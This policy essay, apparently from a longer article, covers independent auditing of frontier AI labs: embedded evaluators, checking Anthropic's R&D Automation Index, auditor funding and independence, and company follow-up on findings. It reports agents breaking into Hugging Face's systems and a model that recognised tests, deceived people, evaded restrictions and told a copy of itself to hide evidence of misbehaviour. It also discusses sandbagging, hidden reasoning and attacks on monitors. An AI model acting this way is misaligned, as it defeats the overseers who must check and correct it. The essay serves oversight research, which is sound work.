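Embedded evaluators usually work in the company's offices. METR took part in the first two assessments of this kind at frontier developers. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Charnock and colleagues note that the second team could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. It also had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

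In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised employee-like access. Amodei presented the arrangement as a way to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices, so these pledges, too, mainly concern compliance.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators start by examining how developers monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended. The evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators could take serious concerns to the board.

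Kalkar and colleagues report that there is already tension over publishing findings, and doubt about whether evaluators will have enough time and information. They also worry that embedding evaluators makes evaluation on the developer's terms seem normal. That is a fair concern about the pledges, which the companies can withdraw. It applies less to inside access itself, because some important estimates can't be checked without it.

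### An estimate that needs an inside auditor

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is one of those estimates. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges using its own models to make the ratings.

Outsiders can draw one conclusion from the published numbers. Let t be the true share of work that Claude leads. Suppose the rater correctly labels a share s of that work and wrongly labels a share f of the remaining work as led by Claude. The index will then show

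reading = s × t + f × (1 − t)

The February reading was under 1%, so f can't have been much above 1%. If f was the same in August, false labels explain at most about one of the 26 points, and a constant error of this kind can't have produced the rise.

A change in the rating could have raised the reading. Anthropic might have used a newer model as the rater, or its staff might have begun to document their work differently. If the true-positive rate (s) was 90% and the false-positive rate (f) had grown to 10% by August, a reading of 26% would mean a true share of 20%.

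An auditor could test this by having people rate a random sample of the work without seeing the model's ratings. With 200 items, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. The auditor would also have to check how Anthropic divided its research into items and weighted them, since a few large projects may matter more than many small ones. The auditor would need records of unreleased research to do this.

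Anthropic's index is outside the three areas that Charnock and colleagues would examine first. But METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to analyse how much AI automation is accelerating their progress, and that analysis would be a natural time to check the index.

### Money, access and a small profession

A developer that chooses its auditor, pays it and decides what it may see can get a mild report without falsifying anything, by inviting a less demanding auditor next time. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Of the 15 model evaluation reports on METR's list, 12 were produced in partnership with developers. The other three had no company involvement and covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

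Tech Policy Press published a proposal for frontier companies to pay for assessments through a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help set up. Auditors would then no longer be paid directly by the companies they audit. But the Forum represents the developers, so someone else would have to choose the auditors. Kalkar and colleagues want a separate administrator to manage such a fund. Brundage and colleagues would ban payment by the audited company at their two highest levels, but accept it with safeguards at lower levels.

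Auditors' access to information is harder to arrange than their funding. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitrator settle disputes, and that auditors be free to report that they had too little evidence for a conclusion, so that a company gains nothing by withholding evidence. They cite a case from Michigan, where the state's auditor general asked the unemployment agency for data about an automated system. The agency depended on an outside supplier for the data and did not provide a complete and credible set on time. Even a public auditor could not overcome this dependence, which suggests that a law on AI audits should also bind a system's suppliers.

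*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as a property of the whole arrangement, not just the evaluator. It covers whether evaluators can publish their results, repeat the evaluation and continue it. METR's gpt-oss review falls short on publication because METR needed OpenAI's permission to publish.

There are also few auditors, and many of them move in the same circles as the developers' staff. Kalkar and colleagues warn of a "monoculture" in which everyone has similar ideas about which risks matter. The literature on AI auditing has the same problem. Stephen Casper co-wrote *Audit Cards*, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* and the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues. METR's staff helped write that proposal and AEF-1, and METR carries out assessments of the kind these two documents describe.

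None of this makes the proposals wrong, and some overlap is hard to avoid in a new field. Training, certification and teams drawn from several organisations would help. Kalkar and colleagues point to forensic laboratories, whose staff take independent proficiency tests. A similar test for AI auditors could give candidates a benchmark and a results file with planted errors, then count how many errors they find. Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice, which may add staff faster than expertise.

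### Political distrust

Some critics fear that auditors will impose their own views about which risks deserve attention. Others object that the rules already reflect the developers' views. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have the government act only on an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Most everyday harms from AI, such as an unfair decision about a job applicant, fall far below that threshold.

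Kalkar and colleagues reply that lawmakers should decide which risks require an audit, and auditors should only apply the criteria. The choice of criteria would still be political, but it would be clear who is responsible for it. Checking an estimate is also less divisive than deciding what to do about it. Two auditors who disagree about whether a company should release a model can still agree that a stored answer is wrong.

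Polls suggest that Americans would accept such a system. In one by Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification organisations, 67% had a positive impression of the idea, and 56% trusted independent experts to develop safeguards for AI. Few respondents can have dealt with such organisations, though, and their support might fall after the first disputed audit.

### Models that recognise tests

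An auditor may also get a false result because the model recognises the test. While assessing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) saw the model reason about its test environment and show considerable situational awareness. OpenAI had reported that the model tried to deceive people or get around restrictions more often, and had in some cases told another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR warned that further training might only teach models to evade monitoring better. It considers this impossible to check in an ordinary pre-release assessment, because the auditor would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

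Reading a model's written reasoning offers some protection against deliberate underperformance. In a 2025 experiment, METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect this from the reasoning. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and judged it unlikely that the model was underperforming on purpose. But this method fails if training has taught a model to hide its reasoning, and METR had only OpenAI's assurance that it had not trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that way.

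An auditor with inside access to the training records can check that assurance directly, and an embedded evaluator can study how the model behaves in the company's everyday work, where it has fewer cues that it is being tested. At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues include a search for deliberate underperformance that uses access to the model's internal workings. Neither they nor METR claims to have a method that reliably exposes a model that is good at hiding its capabilities.

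### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined what happened after outside evaluators reported problems. Casper and three colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 findings as evidence of a possible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks, and 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

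For 154 of those 179 findings (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 hazards, but only one case led to binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of serious findings that had no recorded response. The study counts a response only if the company publicly linked it to the finding, so a developer that fixed a fault without saying so would appear not to have responded. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would also give companies time to fix problems before publication, which could make their responses harder to trace. But if nobody documents a response, outsiders can't tell whether the fault is still there.

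The gpt-oss review is better documented than most. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why, and METR published its own assessment, so readers can see where the two disagree. Charnock and colleagues want developers to do something similar after every embedded assessment, including a plan for carrying out the recommendations they accept and regular progress updates.
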